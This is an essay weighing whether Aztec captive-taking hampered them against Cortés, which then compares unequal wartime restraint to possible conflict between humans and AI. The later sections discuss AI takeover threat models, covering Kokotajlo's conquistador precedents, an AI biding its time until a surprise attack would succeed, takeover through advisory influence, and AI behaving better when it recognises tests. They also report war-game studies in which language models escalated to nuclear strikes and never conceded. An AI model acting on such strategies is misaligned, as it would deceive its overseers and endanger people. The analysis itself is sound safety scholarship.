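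The battle of Otumba gives little support to the argument that trying to take captives lost the Aztecs the war. If it did, Otumba is probably where it happened, because the Aztecs never again caught the Spaniards so weak and so far from help. But Cortés thought the Aztecs lost there because they were so crowded that they could neither fight nor run, and he says the battle stopped when one of their leaders fell. The crowding doesn't show that they wanted prisoners, since warriors who meant to kill with clubs would also have pressed in close.

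### Xochimilco

In April 1521, while Cortés was subduing the towns around the lakes, the Mexica seized him at Xochimilco. Bernal Díaz, in the 1844 translation on Project Gutenberg, writes that this happened because Cortés's horse, either too fat or too tired, fell among the enemy. Warriors pulled Cortés from the saddle and were carrying him off when some Tlaxcalans and a soldier named Cristóbal de Olea fought their way to him. Cortés escaped with a head wound, and Olea suffered three severe wounds.

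The Mexica had the Spanish commander on the ground and seized him when they could have killed him, as the tactical version of the argument predicts.

The Mexica had better luck a day or so later with some Spaniards who had gone to rob houses on the lake. Warriors in canoes wounded most of the looters and carried off four alive. Cuauhtemoc questioned the four about the army's size, its wounded and the purpose of the expedition. He then had their arms and legs cut off and sent to towns that had made peace with Cortés. Prisoners could therefore be useful in the war as well as for sacrifice. Bernal Díaz also counts at least four Spaniards killed in the fighting at Xochimilco, so the Mexica were both killing and capturing Spaniards in the same few days.

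### The defeat of 30 June 1521

On the anniversary of the flight, in the second month of the siege, Cortés sent three divisions to fight their way to the great market in Tlatelolco. His own division crossed a gap in the causeway that his men had filled only with wood and reeds. The Mexica drew back to lure it on, then attacked in force, and the Spaniards fled into the gap. Cortés, in *Mexicas Inflict Casualties on the Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004), describes water so full of men that there seemed to be no room for a straw to float. Mexica in canoes came up the canal and took Spaniards alive.

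The sources give different counts of the Spaniards killed or captured. In *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004), Cortés admits that 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than a thousand allies were killed. Bernal Díaz gives 62 prisoners in his chapter heading and 60 in the text, then also gives 60 as the total loss of all three divisions. According to the Florentine Codex, in a passage translated by Fitch (2004), the Mexica captured 53 Spaniards and four horses, along with many Tlaxcalans and people of Texcoco, Chalco and Xochimilco. The Codex's chapter heading seems to attribute the 53 to "the count of the Spaniards", so it may not be an independent Mexica figure.

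Some of the 53 may have been dead before they reached the temple, since Cortés says that the Mexica took the Spaniards there "both living and dead" and cut out their hearts. By Bernal Díaz's count, the Mexica threw fourteen Spanish heads at the three divisions that day and claimed that some belonged to Cortés and his captains.

Cortés and Bernal Díaz disagree even about the death of Cristóbal de Guzmán, whom they both knew. Guzmán was bringing Cortés a horse when the enemy reached him. Cortés says they killed him there. Díaz says they took him to Cuauhtemoc, kept him alive for eighteen days, and sacrificed him last.

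Capturing most of these men rather than killing them made no difference to the battle. They were floundering in a canal, some without weapons, and a warrior in a canoe risked little by hauling one out. Cortés was the exception, because he still had a dozen or more men around him. He was pulling people from the water when several of the enemy tried to carry him off. He credits his escape to Antonio de Quiñones, the captain of his guard, and to a youth who died saving him. Bernal Díaz writes that the chiefs had already seized Cortés, and that Olea, who had rescued him at Xochimilco, cut one of them down and was killed.

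An eighteenth-century *History of Mexico* adds a Texcocan prince and a Tlaxcalan named Temacatzin to Cortés's rescuers. It argues, as Prescott later did, that the Mexica could often have killed Cortés, and that he survived because they were eager to offer so illustrious a victim to their gods. No Mexica witness confirms this motive, but the Mexica tried to carry him away, which they would not have done if they had only wanted him dead.

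### What the captives were worth alive

Taking these prisoners alive gave the Mexica advantages that killing them on the causeway would not have. Alvarado's men could see their comrades on the temple platform and recognised them by their white skin. Cuauhtemoc sent the prisoners' hands, feet and bearded faces to the towns that had joined Cortés, and his priests promised that every Spaniard would be dead within days.

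The allies believed it. They had already lost more than 1,200 men, and most of the survivors now went home without telling anyone. Bernal Díaz says that about forty stayed with Cortés, fifty with his captain Sandoval and eighty with Alvarado, out of tens of thousands. Nothing else the Mexica did during the siege came so close to breaking it. The Mexica attacked the Spanish camps every day but could not take them. After twelve or thirteen days, with the Spaniards still alive, Texcoco sent more than 2,000 warriors, and the Tlaxcalans followed.

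Captive-taking also hurt the Aztecs because it made the Spaniards unwilling to surrender. Those who watched the sacrifices learned that their hearts would be cut out if they were captured, and Bernal Díaz thanked God for saving him from such a death.

### Pikes, stakes and crossbows

In other respects the Mexica changed their methods quickly. At Xochimilco they met a cavalry charge with long pikes tipped with swords that the Spaniards had lost in the flight, and wounded four horses. Daniel cites this fight, on narrow ground beside a bridge, as one of the few times they halted the horsemen.

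The Mexica drove stakes into the lake bed to stop the brigantines. Martin thinks the stakes effectively controlled where the ships could go, but they did so only for some weeks. On 30 June the Mexica killed two men on a stranded ship and tied ropes to it to tow it away. The crews then discovered that they could break through the stakes with a stiff breeze and hard rowing, and Bernal Díaz says the crews no longer feared the stakes.

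The Mexica also armoured their canoes and attacked before dawn. They made captured Spaniards teach them to shoot five crossbows, but this had almost no effect. Every night they dug out the gaps that their enemies had filled by day, which delayed the fall of the city, according to Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 37*. After one three-day lull, Cortés found the breaches stronger than before, as he reports in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan*.

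Martin takes these responses as proof that the Mexica treated the war as a set of technical problems for a whole army to solve, rather than a series of contests between men seeking prisoners. But Clendinnen had already granted that they were inventive in everything except the duty to take important captives alive, so the new tactics fit her view equally well. On 30 June, the false retreat and the hidden canoes helped the Mexica take prisoners. The second premise is therefore partly true. The Mexica killed Spaniards whenever they had to, but still tried to carry some off, even when it was risky.

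### Twenty men

To gauge how much taking captives could have harmed the Mexica, suppose that they overpowered 100 Spaniards over the whole war, and that 20 of these got away only because their captors wanted them alive. Both numbers are invented, since nobody counted the rescues. The table compares those 20 men with figures that have some basis.

| Comparison | Spaniards | 20 men as a share |
|---|---|---|
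| Dead in the flight, Cortés's figure | 150 | 13% |
| Dead in the flight, modern estimates | 800–1,200 | about 2% |
| Lost on 30 June 1521, Florentine Codex | 53 | 38% |
| Growth of the army before the siege | about 350 | 6% |
| Army at the muster before the siege | 928 | 2% |

The last two rows need explaining. Daniel reports that when Cortés prepared to leave Tlaxcala at the end of 1520 he had 580 men, in nine companies of sixty foot soldiers and four squadrons of ten horsemen. Bernal Díaz's muster the following spring adds up to 928, so in a few months newcomers had exceeded losses by about 350 men. For rescues to have saved as many men, at the invented rate of one rescue for every five Spaniards overpowered, the Mexica would have had to overpower some 1,740 Spaniards, almost twice as many as Cortés had that spring.

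Clendinnen was right that the Spaniards had no secure source of replacements, since they depended on ships that might not come. But the ships did come, and 20 more Spanish deaths would not have kept the men aboard away.

The sum may still understate how much captive-taking hurt the Aztecs, because it leaves out the blows that warriors held back. In one assault on a gap, Bernal Díaz counts four Spaniards killed and more than thirty wounded, and he describes other days with many wounds and few deaths. Warriors striking to disable rather than kill could explain these numbers, but so could armour, since Cortés had told his men to protect their heads, necks and legs. Many of the wounds also came from stones and darts, which warriors did not throw to take captives.

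### If the man rescued was Cortés

An average is misleading if one of the twenty was the commander. The Mexica seized Cortés at Xochimilco before the siege began. Antonio de Villafaña, a friend of the governor of Cuba, was then organising a plot among Narváez's former soldiers at Cortés's base in Texcoco. They planned to stab Cortés at dinner and had chosen an officer to help replace him. If the Mexica had killed him first, the army would have had two factions and no agreed leader. Bernal Díaz thought the planned murder would have led to endless divisions and the loss of New Spain, though Díaz was a loyal supporter of Cortés.

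By 30 June Sandoval was available to succeed Cortés, who was wounded and exhausted and handed him command of all three divisions that day. Food was already short in the city, and Tlaxcala and Texcoco had their own reasons to finish the war. But the alliance was fragile. When the Mexica threw down the heads and shouted that Cortés was dead, the Tlaxcalans with Alvarado believed them and panicked. Most of the allies soon left even though he was alive. If one of the heads had been his, fewer allies might have come back.

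Cortés's death could have saved Tenochtitlan in 1521, but it would probably not have saved the empire for long, because more Spaniards would have come and smallpox had already weakened it. Warriors intent on killing him might also have failed, since his guards would have fought just as hard.

Cortés also wanted Cuauhtemoc alive, as he writes in *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender*, but he could use a captive ruler to stop the fighting. The Mexica seem to have wanted Cortés alive to sacrifice him, though killing him on the spot would have harmed the Spaniards just as much.

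### Close order and horses

Daniel thinks the Spaniards won because they used better tactics. Their infantry fought in tight formation, a practice Spanish armies had refined in Italy, where pikemen, swordsmen and gunners learned to protect one another. The cavalry then broke up the enemy's units. He divides the battle of Otumba into four phases: the two sides met, the Spanish infantry and their allies held the Aztecs in place, horsemen repeatedly charged through the Aztec ranks until they broke, and the Spaniards chased the fleeing Aztecs. He thinks the cavalry charges mattered more than the death of the Aztec commander.

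This may also explain why the Mexica found Spaniards hard to capture. Bernal Díaz says any soldier who left the ranks to chase an Indian captain was wounded at once and in great danger. The Mexica took their prisoners when the Spaniards were out of formation, from a crowd in a canal or a party of looters. A warrior would have had much the same difficulty killing a man in a closed line as dragging him out of it.

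Daniel follows Hassig in arguing that Aztec soldiers stood about six feet apart, because a man needs room to swing a *macuahuitl*. That would have left gaps for Spanish swordsmen and horses. Martin disagrees, quoting Bernal Díaz on Mexica "charging with closed ranks" and on Tlaxcalans "in close formation", and another conquistador who admired the perfect order of their squadrons. Cortés's complaint that the Aztecs at Otumba got in each other's way also suggests that they stood close together.

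The two descriptions may be of different moments in a battle. Men who began well spaced could have bunched up as thousands tried to surround a few hundred Spaniards. Still, the eyewitnesses are better evidence than an inference from the length of a club, so Daniel's claim of an open formation is doubtful. His point about horses does not depend on it, because a packed crowd without long pikes can be as helpless against cavalry as a thin line, and harder to escape from.

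A larger weakness in his account is that the city fell to a siege, although he says the open battlefield decided the Aztecs' fate. Horses were of little use among the canals and houses until the attackers had pulled the houses down. He reasonably replies that Cortés could not have begun the siege without victories in the open, but those victories would have achieved little without the people who filled the canals and brought the food.

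### Smallpox and allies

The Mexica would have faced the same smallpox epidemic if they had taken no captives. The disease struck Tlaxcala and Texcoco as well as Tenochtitlan, but it struck few of the Spaniards, most of whom had probably caught it as children. If it killed only one warrior in twenty from an army of 20,000, the Mexica lost 1,000 men, which is more than the number of Spaniards at the siege. The real loss was probably much higher. Smallpox also killed the Mexica ruler while Cortés was rebuilding his army.

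The allies mattered even more directly. Cortés's three land divisions began the siege with about 600 Spaniards and 24,000 indigenous soldiers, or forty for every Spaniard, and the numbers grew. Xochimilco, where the Mexica had almost captured Cortés, changed sides, as did several Otomi villages, he reports in *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies* (Fitch, 2004). Other lake towns brought canoes. The allies sometimes blocked the causeways when the Spaniards needed to retreat, so Alvarado sent his Tlaxcalans away every night. They also suffered most of the deaths, and on 30 June they lost about twenty men for every Spaniard lost.

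Cortés's Indigenous allies fought by much the same customs as the Mexica. Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan had taken captives from each other for generations, including in the flower wars. At Xochimilco the Tlaxcalans captured five Mexica chiefs. Sahagún's informants say that both sides took captives and killed in the fighting after the June defeat. If the custom crippled an army, it should have crippled Cortés's too, because these allies made up nearly all of it.

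Clendinnen's partial answer is that the custom of taking captives would have hindered Mexica and Tlaxcalans equally when they fought each other, leaving only the Spaniards with an advantage, and that so few Spaniards led the attack that each one mattered. This is plausible if the two indigenous sides were so evenly matched that the Spaniards decided the result, but much less so for a siege in which the defenders were starving and the attackers could draw on support from half of central Mexico.

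### The Maya and the Inca

The Maya, in Yucatán and Guatemala, had an older and in some ways stronger tradition of taking captives. According to EBSCO's *Mayan and Aztec military history*, their kings sent elite soldiers to seize important people from rival cities, and a new king needed captives for his inauguration. The raids were meant to raise the victor's prestige, not to win territory. Yet the Spaniards, who began their conquest of Yucatán in 1527, needed some twenty years to control the north, and the last independent Maya kingdom, in the forests of northern Guatemala, held out until 1697. This suggests that a tradition of taking captives did not make a people easy to conquer, though most of the evidence for the Maya tradition comes from centuries before the Spaniards arrived.

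The Inca did not promote soldiers for bringing back captives to sacrifice, and they lost their empire even faster than the Aztecs lost theirs. With fewer than 200 men, Francisco Pizarro captured their ruler, Atahualpa, in November 1532. He entered Cuzco, the capital, a year later. An Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, but the Spaniards already held the center of the empire.

Taking captives was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a quick defeat. Political organisation fits the two cases better. The Maya had many small states and no single capital to seize, while Pizarro, like Cortés, found one ruler to capture and many subjects willing to change sides. The comparison can't rule out that captive-taking had a small effect at Tenochtitlan, because the Maya might have held out even longer if they had fought differently.

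### Martin's verdict

Martin concludes that the idea of captive-taking as a factor in the war "should be discarded". He follows Hassig in treating indigenous allies as the main cause of the Spanish victory. He also relies on Restall's later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), which describes the empire breaking apart politically and Cortés having much less control over events. Martin thinks simple explanations no longer work after Restall's book.

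Martin is right that captive-taking did not decide the war. An army of captive-takers won it alongside the Spaniards, who could easily have replaced as many men as were rescued. But captive-taking may still have contributed to the Mexica defeat, and Martin does not discuss the two occasions on which the Mexica seized Cortés and lost him. He grants that warriors had reasons to want captives, and at Xochimilco, at least, they seem to have tried to take Cortés alive when they could have killed him.

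The claim that holds up is close to Restall's 2003 claim that taking captives hampered the Mexica. The practice probably saved some Spaniards, but too few to make much difference to the size of their army. It may also have saved Cortés twice, and his death could have delayed the fall of Tenochtitlan or, less probably, prevented it.

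## The parallel with an AI that does not share human limits in conflict

If taking captives hampered the Mexica at all, it was because they kept a limit that the Spaniards did not. People fighting an artificial intelligence (AI) could be at the same kind of disadvantage if they refused to do things in war that the AI was willing to do. Several writers on AI have drawn lessons from the conquest of Mexico, but the main comparisons are based on technology, experience, surprise, broken promises and alliances, not captive-taking. The closest argument about unequal restraint comes from a philosopher who does not mention the Aztecs.

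### What writers on AI took from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, asked whether an AI would need overwhelming power to take over the world. Many people assumed that it would, because an AI that began in one laboratory would have very little money or equipment compared with everyone else. Kokotajlo answered with the examples of three small European forces that beat much richer opponents. They were led by Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers and by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

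Kokotajlo credits the conquerors with modest advantages in technology and in "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which he thinks came from experience of earlier conquests. They quickly found allies among people they barely knew, and they could tell when they would get away with breaking their word. He infers that an AI with a similar lead might not need new physical technology. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda could be enough.

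The essay does not mention captives. Later online discussion of the conquest included a list of Aztec mistakes, among them taking captives and letting Cortés cross the causeways into the city unharmed. Captive-taking could not explain Kokotajlo's pattern, because neither the Inca nor the states around the Indian Ocean promoted soldiers for bringing home victims.

Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian, and some of his history is wrong. He describes Tlaxcala as a city thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, who had never conquered it. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he retracted this after reading three long histories. The retraction is reasonable for Afonso, whose victories did not depend on an epidemic, but less reasonable for Tenochtitlan, which smallpox had struck before the siege.

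By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors made the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so the Spaniards were at most about 1 per cent of the army. The conquest is a poor example of a small force conquering a large one, unless gathering the allies counts as part of the feat.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk with questions on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey him, beats his rivals one at a time, and uses the allies he gains from each victory in the next fight. This fairly describes Cortés's campaign around the lakes, but it leaves out how much the Tlaxcalans and the faction in Texcoco were using Cortés for their own wars.

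### Ruthlessness is not intelligence

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a later LessWrong essay written with a great deal of help from AI, adds ruthlessness to the list. It says that Cortés had modest advantages in "information, coordination, and willingness to use violence". It then argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would have a much larger lead in strategic foresight and could steer human institutions wherever it liked. This second step leaves out the willingness to use violence, so the essay treats an advantage that came partly from conduct as evidence about intelligence.

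Suppose two equally able commanders meet under a promise of safety, which one keeps and the other breaks by taking his rival prisoner. The result shows what each was prepared to do, not that the captor was cleverer. Moctezuma could have had Cortés seized or killed at any time in the first days of the visit. Whatever Moctezuma's reasons for not doing so, his capture does not measure the difference in intelligence between the two men.

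Kokotajlo is right to count knowing when treachery will succeed as a skill. Alvarado was as ruthless at the festival of Toxcatl as Cortés had been at Cholula, but the Spaniards lost the city because of Alvarado's massacre. The skill was useful only to someone willing to be treacherous, though, and a commander with better judgement than Cortés might have decided to keep his word.

A very capable AI might therefore observe limits in a conflict, and a mediocre one might gain by ignoring them. The conquest does not show how much more intelligent than people an AI would have to be to win. Kokotajlo says his conclusion is even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience, since an even smaller lead would then be enough. This is true only if an AI would have whatever else made the conquistadors win. If they won mainly because the Aztecs had many enemies, an AI would need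 to find people with similar grievances.

### Why limits on war need something in common

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, deals much more directly with restraint. He considers AI systems that have goals conflicting with ours, can reason about what an opponent will do, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out systems vastly stronger than people, because they would have as little reason to bargain with us as a person has to bargain with ants.

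Goldstein begins with a standard puzzle about war. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer to divide it peacefully. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the total, each can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total by fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each side more than 0.4.

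The bargain can fail if the sides disagree about their chances. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of victory, each expects 0.56 from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely with AI, whose abilities are hard to measure and which has never fought a war against people. A bargain can also fail because one side is growing stronger. People might refuse terms today if they expected the AI to be powerful enough to demand better ones next year.

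These are reasons why a war might start. Goldstein's third worry is that neither side could keep the war limited once it had started. He gives each side a choice between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

In this game, if one side keeps a limit, the other does better by keeping it too, which is worth 0.4, than by breaking it, which is worth 0.3. But neither side can be sure what the other will do. If *q* is the probability that the other side will hold back, limited war is worth 0.4*q* and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so limited war is better only when *q* is above 0.5. Two sides that would both prefer a limited war will therefore fight a total one if each thinks the other will probably do so.

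Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, explained how opponents can settle on a limit without discussing it. They look for a focal point, an option that stands out and that each expects the other to notice. People asked to pick the same positive number without conferring tend to choose 1. In war, a river, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. A coastline makes a good limit because an army has either crossed the water or not, whereas advancing a few more miles on land is a matter of degree. In the Korean War, China and the United States kept the fighting to Korea.

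Schelling thought it important that a limit apply to both sides, so that each could answer a breach in kind. An army that spares the enemy's civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein argues that an AI may have nothing to match what people want to protect:

- It may have no civilians, because any copy of a general-purpose system could be put to military use.
- It may have no cities or territory, and the data centres it runs on may stand inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing their own civilians.
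- It may be immune to biological weapons, so an agreement not to use them would protect only humans.
- It may have no prisoners or hostages whose treatment could depend on how it treated ours.

People and AI would also have no earlier war with each other to use as a precedent. Tit for tat, the strategy of treating an opponent as it has just treated you, would be hard to apply because neither side could be sure which of its actions matched the other's.

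Aztec war had focal points of the kind Schelling described, such as the fall of the main temple and the release of captured nobles in the early flower war with Chalco. The Spaniards recognised neither convention.

Goldstein's point about symmetry fits the siege of Tenochtitlan well. Cortés could starve the families of the men he was fighting, but his own men's families were mostly across the ocean, so the Mexica could threaten only the towns that had joined him. This asymmetry was a bigger disadvantage for them than any wish to take captives, and it would have remained even if every Mexica warrior had fought to kill.

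But having something in common is not enough to make enemies agree on limits. Both sides in Mexico took prisoners, and each had reason to want its own men back alive. Yet they never agreed to spare prisoners, and the Mexica went on sacrificing Spaniards while the Spaniards went on branding slaves.

Retaliation also does not have to be in kind. An AI with goals would presumably care about its hardware, its electricity supply or its ability to keep running, and people could threaten those. Goldstein takes up a proposal the physicist Leo Szilard made in 1955, that opponents publish a "price list" for attacks. Each human city might be matched to a particular cluster of computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking the other. This suggests that people and AI would have more trouble finding an obvious limit than enforcing one.

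Goldstein's other remedies would make AI systems more like people. Developers could separate civilian from military systems, give AIs bodies, or give them their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. But territory would strengthen the AIs, and he says elsewhere in the paper that bargains that strengthen one side are unstable, because that side can then demand more. An AI state with its own land and resources would be easier to recognise as an opponent, but it could also be harder to defeat.

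### When breaking a limit pays

In Goldstein's game, a side does worse by breaking restraint alone than by sharing it. Someone planning a surprise attack may expect the opposite. Suppose instead that the payoffs to each side in one round of conflict are these:

| What this side does | If the other side holds back | If the other side does not |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Breaks restraint | 5 | 1 |

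In a single round, each side does better by breaking restraint, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side doesn't. A focal point cannot help, because both sides may know exactly where the limit is and still have reason to cross it.

Restraint can survive if the two sides expect to meet again. Suppose each side holds back until the other breaks restraint, and never holds back after that. Let *w* be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower if the next round may never come, or if the side cares little about the future. Holding back in every round is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). Breaking restraint now brings 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) in total.

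Holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. That is the most favourable case, because the punishment never ends. If the injured side retaliated for only one round and then forgave, *w* would have to be 1.

Neighbouring cities that fight every year might give the next war a weight of 0.9. Holding back is then worth 30 to each of them, and breaking restraint is worth 14. An invader who expects to win once and never fight this enemy again might give the next round a weight of 0.1. For him, holding back is worth about 3.3 and breaking restraint about 5.1. The neighbour and the invader could be equally intelligent, and equally cruel or kind, but they behave differently because only the neighbour expects to fight the same enemy again.

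The flower war with Chalco may have ended because a plan by Azcapotzalco to conquer Chalco would have left neither side expecting any more yearly contests.

Rivalry can also make an invader think less about the long term. Cortés had good reason to hurry, since the governor of Cuba wanted the conquest for himself. An AI that expected a rival system to act first might likewise attack before it was sure of winning, which would make it less restrained but also easier to beat.

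The calculation still assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose that breaking restraint has a probability *k* of eliminating the other side, after which the winner gets 5 in every round. If the attempt fails, both sides get 1 from then on. Restraint then holds only if *w*(1 − *k*) ≥ 0.5. Even the neighbours with a weight of 0.9 will break restraint if they think the chance of eliminating the other side is more than about 44 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent or more, they will break it however much weight they give to future rounds.

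This model describes the danger from AI better than the captive argument does. An AI that was growing stronger might hold back for years because a surprise attack would probably fail, then attack when its chances improved. People could learn little from its earlier behaviour about whether it accepted the limit. The numbers are invented, but any payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result, with different thresholds.

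In the model, a side that goes on observing a limit alone also gets 0 in each round when it could have had 1. Unless the first blow is decisive, most of the loss comes from failing to change how it fights afterwards. The Mexica had largely made that change by the summer of 1520.

### Four kinds of adversary

An adversary who crosses a line in war may not know that the line exists. He may know it and exploit the other side's trust, he may be following rules of his own, or he may have no rules at all. The best response differs in each case, even when the harm is the same.

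The Spaniards could not have known at first what the Mexica expected of a guest or an envoy, and Cortés seems to have misread Moctezuma's gifts. But someone who does not know a norm can be told, and ignorance is unlikely to last long in a war. It is an especially poor description of present AI systems. Kokotajlo imagined in 2020 that an AI might escape from its training environment knowing only a few general facts about its makers, but developers now train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including the laws of war and many accounts of people breaking them.

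Explaining the norm to someone who already exploits it is useless, and may help him. Pizarro promised Atahualpa peace, then ambushed him at their meeting. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, drawing on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, suggested that the conquistadors succeeded by doing things outside their victims' frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to talks and kidnapping him. Another replied that the Inca understood deception perfectly well, and that European kings had walked into ambushes too. The reply is convincing. The Aztecs also used false retreats and hidden troops, so they already understood treachery. They may have lacked a good estimate of how likely these particular strangers were to use it. The defence against such an opponent is to avoid situations in which everything depends on his good faith.

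The Spaniards issued formal summons and pardons, so they are best classed as adversaries who follow different rules. A ruler who understood those rules could have predicted some of what the Spaniards did, but they broke the rules often enough to make such predictions risky.

*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a post comparing the Aztecs with the peoples of Australia and New Zealand, describes learning an opponent's language, norms and factions as one of the more robust things a weaker side can do. A reader replied that the Spaniards were legalistic, so allying with them quickly was a fairly safe strategy. The author answered that the Aztecs could not easily have seen this, especially as Cortés was acting without his king's permission. Tlaxcala's privileges under Spanish rule support the reader, but the Tlaxcalans had fought Cortés first. They were also useful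 to him because Tenochtitlan was still undefeated, so not everyone could have had the same bargain.

An adversary who has no norms considers only what he stands to gain or lose. He may still hold back, as the invader in the repeated game would if he expected to need the other side's cooperation for years. He will stop holding back when he no longer expects to need it.

A single encounter rarely shows which kind of adversary one is facing. Cortés's massacre at Cholula could have meant that he did not know how guests should behave, that he knew and took advantage, or that he believed he was punishing treason. People would have the same difficulty interpreting an AI that violated a norm, and the AI's own explanation might be unreliable. Developers have one advantage over Moctezuma, who could not repeat the encounter under different conditions. They can test an AI system many times before relying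 on it, though a system that recognised the tests might behave better in them.

### Needing subjects, and needing a war

The Spaniards needed living subjects, so they had a reason to stop killing once a town gave in. An AI might have no such reason if machines could do all the work it needed, because human survivors would then be worth nothing to it as labour. Until then, it would depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, which would give it a reason for restraint. To preserve such a reason, Goldstein suggests that people trade with AI systems and give them property and contract rights to make trade easier, though this works only as long as people have something to sell.

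A stronger side's conduct can depend greatly on what it expects to gain, as it did in New Zealand. According to *Some random thoughts*, the Māori did less badly under British settlement than the Aboriginal peoples of Australia, although they still lost most of their land. They could make it clear that a full-scale war would bring the British heavy losses, they had leaders with whom the British could negotiate, and they were more valuable as trading partners. British norms had also changed. Settlement in New Zealand came about fifty years later than in Australia, and by then the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment in Britain and a humanitarian movement was campaigning against such abuses. British self-interest and moral objections both seem to have helped the Māori, though neither protected them very well.

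An AI might also gain control without fighting. Kokotajlo expects that a takeover would mostly not be military, and imagines human factions taking advice from AI systems until the advisers are in charge. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws a similar parallel with the East India Company, a trading firm that came to collect taxes, make laws and run an army in India. The relevant limits would be on lying, acting without permission and taking over decisions that belong to someone else, since limits on killing would not prevent this kind of takeover. Cortés broke limits of this sort when he seized Moctezuma and ruled through him, so his first months in Tenochtitlan are a closer parallel than any of the battles.

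If there were a war, people could drop their own limits, as the Mexica at least partly did and as states have often done under pressure. But some human limits protect the people who observe them. A government that bombed a data centre in its own capital would endanger its own people, unlike a warrior who starts striking to kill. Dropping a limit can also provoke worse treatment. *Some random thoughts* gives the example of Tasmania, where British reprisals against Aboriginal resistance seem to have contributed to the near-destruction of the island's people.

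The largest difference is that people make AI systems and can try to train restraint into them before they have any power, whereas the Mexica had no part in Cortés's upbringing. Goldstein doubts that this training is enough. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of behaviour, and the system may learn a goal that fits the training but leads to different behaviour in a new situation, such as a war with people. The behaviour of existing systems in war games and in real tasks that give them an incentive to overstep limits is therefore better evidence about their restraint than anything Cortés did.

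## How AI systems have treated limits in war games and in practice

Researchers have tested language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in war games where the models play national leaders or advise them. Most of these games involve nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in February, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

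Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Each model took 14 of the 42 sides, counting both sides when it played itself. The table turns Payne's percentages into counts.

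| Model | Tactical nuclear strike or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

The game included random accidents that sometimes made an action more extreme than the player intended. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but GPT-5.2 reached it both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

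Payne writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). But King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. The second wording is safer because Payne's threshold counts every action ranked above a tactical strike, including two that are only threats, so weapons may have been used in fewer than 20 games.

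Eight of the thirty options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one in any game, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of actions. When one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The rules explain some of this. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that conceded usually lost territory and got nothing in return. The players could not end a game by agreement. The briefings also encouraged force. In one, players read that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A human player who wanted to win might also have refused to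 concede under these rules.

The models did observe some limits. Claude never went beyond threatening all-out war, and GPT-5.2 described its strikes as confined to military targets and away from population centres. Payne concludes that the critical threshold for the models was all-out nuclear war, whereas for people it has been the first use of any nuclear weapon. If he is right, the models behaved like an adversary with rules of its own.

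Claude's announcements were also reliable only when little was at stake. Its low-level actions matched them 84 per cent of the time, but most of its higher-level actions went further than announced. The game's rules allowed bluffing, so this is weak evidence that a model would break a promise elsewhere.

### Games with a last turn

In the repeated game described earlier, restraint benefits the players only if they expect more rounds. Payne's tournament roughly tests this, because twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns and the other nine had none.

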